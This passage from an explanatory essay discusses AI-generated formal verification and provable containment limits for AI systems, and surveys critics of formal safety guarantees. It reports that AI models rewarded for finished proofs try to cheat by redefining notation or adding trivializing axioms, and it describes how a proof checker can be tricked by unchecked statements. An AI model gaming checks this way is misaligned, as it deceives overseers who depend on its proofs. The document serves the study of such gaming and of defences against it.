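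| seL4, an operating-system kernel | People | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| A safety checker for the programming language Move | A researcher with Claude | 39,000 | 27 working days |
| libsignal, the encryption library of the Signal messaging app | Mostly AI agents | About 6.5 million | Four weeks |

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the figures for the two older projects. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, partly because AI systems write longer proofs than people do. The Move project offers a better comparison. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, it would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, so Claude made it four or five times faster. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but the researcher, Ilya Sergey, still had to supply new proof strategies.

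The libsignal project, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 as AlphaProof Code, left more of the work to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect it to the library's machine code. Because the proofs are about the machine code, they don't rely on the compiler being correct. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) adds that DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the library, and the system proved both versions insecure. Two bugs are a small sample, but this is good evidence that the specification rules out some real bugs.

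DeepMind's result still rests on assumptions. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) reports that people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model. Reading them at a hundred lines an hour would take one person six or seven working weeks. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic components behave as described, and they cover the library on one kind of processor under Linux. Tom's Hardware notes that they probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copied a user's messages.

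Sophisticated code still takes a lot of work to verify. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified compiler that, like Myreen's, generates machine code while a program runs. Its 6,500 lines of C needed about 485,000 lines of Lean proofs, split between two types of processor. The proofs grew fastest when the developers added optimizations. If verified programs have to give up such optimizations, they will compete with faster unverified ones.

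### How close AI has come to proving a limit

The nearest large-scale result concerns halting. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the software verification company Theorem. The project starts from fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed random data to a software library to make it crash. Its software compiles a library and its harness into one program, then generates the theorem that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker tests it. If Claude finds a real bug, it fixes the library and tries again. The project penalizes such changes, because Claude could otherwise make the theorem easy to prove by removing most of the program.

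OSS-Verify covered 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Each theorem states that the program terminates normally for every input smaller than 64 MB. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody needs to read it.

These theorems fall short of Omohundro's resource limit in two ways. They contain no number, so a program could run for centuries and still satisfy them. Also, the 64 MB mentioned in RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* is the size of the input, not the memory the program uses. The report describes an image-decoder bug that appeared only with about that much input and more than 2 GB of memory.

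Both gaps look fixable. The machine model already describes each instruction, so someone could add an imaginary register like Appel and Felten's to count instructions and ask for a proof that the count never exceeds 10⁹. A similar register could add up the memory that the program requests from Linux. Finding tight bounds for complicated libraries would be harder, but an operator could put a meter around the library and ask the AI to prove that the meter works.

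The shutdown limit needs a different theorem, about the timer and the kernel that stops the program, because the limit has to hold even when the program ignores the signal. OSS-Verify models a single-threaded program and the responses it receives from Linux, but not the kernel's internals. The hardware limit depends mainly on keys that nobody can extract, which is more a problem for chip designers than for provers.

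### Choosing what to prove

When proofs become easy to produce, a narrow or badly worded theorem becomes a bigger risk than a missing proof. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data in pieces. The harness opens its input, requests up to 64 bytes once and closes it. OSS-Verify can prove that this sequence never crashes for any input up to 64 MB. The proof is valid, but it covers only programs that read once. If a program opens a 64-byte input and requests 40 bytes twice, the second request reads 16 bytes past the end of the data, because the library compares each request with the size of the whole input instead of the number of bytes left.

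As a remedy, they propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls, and they have published such harnesses for 29 libraries. These proofs are harder because the sequences can have any length. Someone also has to decide which sequences are legal, and an AI system that decides this wrongly can still leave out the dangerous case.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that a model finds far more bugs by writing proofs when it knows which rule the code should obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known bugs. The model found 8 of them when it wrote informal correctness proofs with no further help, and all 21 when the researchers also told it the rule. Some of Anthropic's recent models recognized many of the older bugs from memory, which would tend to raise the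 lower score, so the real gap may be wider.

Tests of proof-writing also need careful reading for this reason. Theorem reports in *lf-lean* that AI models produced verified Rocq-to-Lean translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. Software generated each specification from the original text, so the models never had to decide what to prove. VeriBench, a set of 113 programming tasks, requires the model to write the theorems as well as the code and the proofs. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* described leading models' results on VeriBench as woeful, although models have improved a lot since.

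DeepMind's researchers had the same experience on a much larger project. Most of their effort went into specifications, and Tom's Hardware quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

The specification for Omohundro's limits is fairly short, but the machinery that enforces them has its own rules. Anthropic's researchers also found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks software as the machine starts. An attacker could use the flaw to run unverified firmware without opening the chip. A proof of the hardware limit that assumed this check worked would be worthless on such a chip.

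### Accepting proofs from an AI

An AI system rewarded for finished proofs may look for ways to avoid proving anything. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that models still try to "cheat", in a project where they wrote proofs of about 5,100 theorems. They can do this in many ways in Lean, such as by defining new notation that changes a theorem's meaning or adding an axiom that makes the theorem trivial.

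*AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that blocks several of these tricks. The host keeps its own copy of the theorem, and the tool accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement from a short list of approved axioms. For speed, the tool assumes that Lean's kernel has already checked everything in the file. It can therefore accept an invalid proof if the file inserts unchecked statements directly, so a host facing a determined adversary should use a slower tool that repeats the kernel's check.

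The kernel bugs that researchers found in July 2026 showed that even the final check can fail. By November, Lean's developers had better defences. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, the Lean community ran it through several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The community also converted the proof into a form that contained no runnable code, so it could not interfere with the checkers.

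A host could check proofs about a container in the same way. The remaining risk is that all the checkers share a mistake, or that the theorem itself contains one. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians have studied it since 1859. A specification for a new AI system, by contrast, would be much longer, and few people would have read it.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

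Critics including Andrew Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (who bet against the unpickable lock) and Wei Dai argue that the hard part is the specification and the world model, and that safety is a property of whole systems. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer this objection, because it isn't mainly about the effort of proving things.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof gives certainty only about symbols, and that the most worrying threats involve parts of the world too complex to model. For example, to prove that the DNA synthesizer in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario never makes a dangerous virus, someone would have to define which sequences are dangerous. That depends on what each virus does in a human body, which biologists cannot predict from the sequence with anything like the certainty of a proof.

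In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro argued that engineers can limit the probability of physical failures, the damage they do and an attacker's ability to cause them. Designers can also choose rules that are easier to state. For instance, a synthesizer could make only sequences from an approved list, and proving that it obeyed would not require a model of the human body. Biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list, and researchers would lose access to harmless sequences not yet approved.

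Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can overestimate risks, as engineers do when they design a bridge for more weight than it will carry. The operator can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when the two disagree. In the tank example, a pressure gauge would show after a few minutes that the pressure was rising too fast. This method works only if the danger develops slowly enough and a safe backup exists. A persuasive lie told to an employee, for instance, may not show up on any instrument.

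An accident can happen in a whole system even if every component does what its designers specified. An operator might confine an AI system with a perfect proof, then give it a new tool under pressure from a customer, or copy its output to an unprotected machine. The proof does not cover these decisions. Metz writes in The New York Times that designers of verified software in general cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

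Defenders of verification don't have to claim it covers everything. Barrett, who now runs a startup that verifies software with AI, told Metz, "It is possible to do something that was not possible before." The libsignal and OSS-Verify results support his claim, at least for software with a clear specification.

The critics' objections are strongest against theorems such as "this AI system causes no serious harm", which require a model of people and much of the physical world. They are weaker against Omohundro's limits, which can be written as formulas about machines, bytes and instructions without defining harm. But Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to safe AGI depends on theorems about harm, and AI has not yet made those much easier to write.
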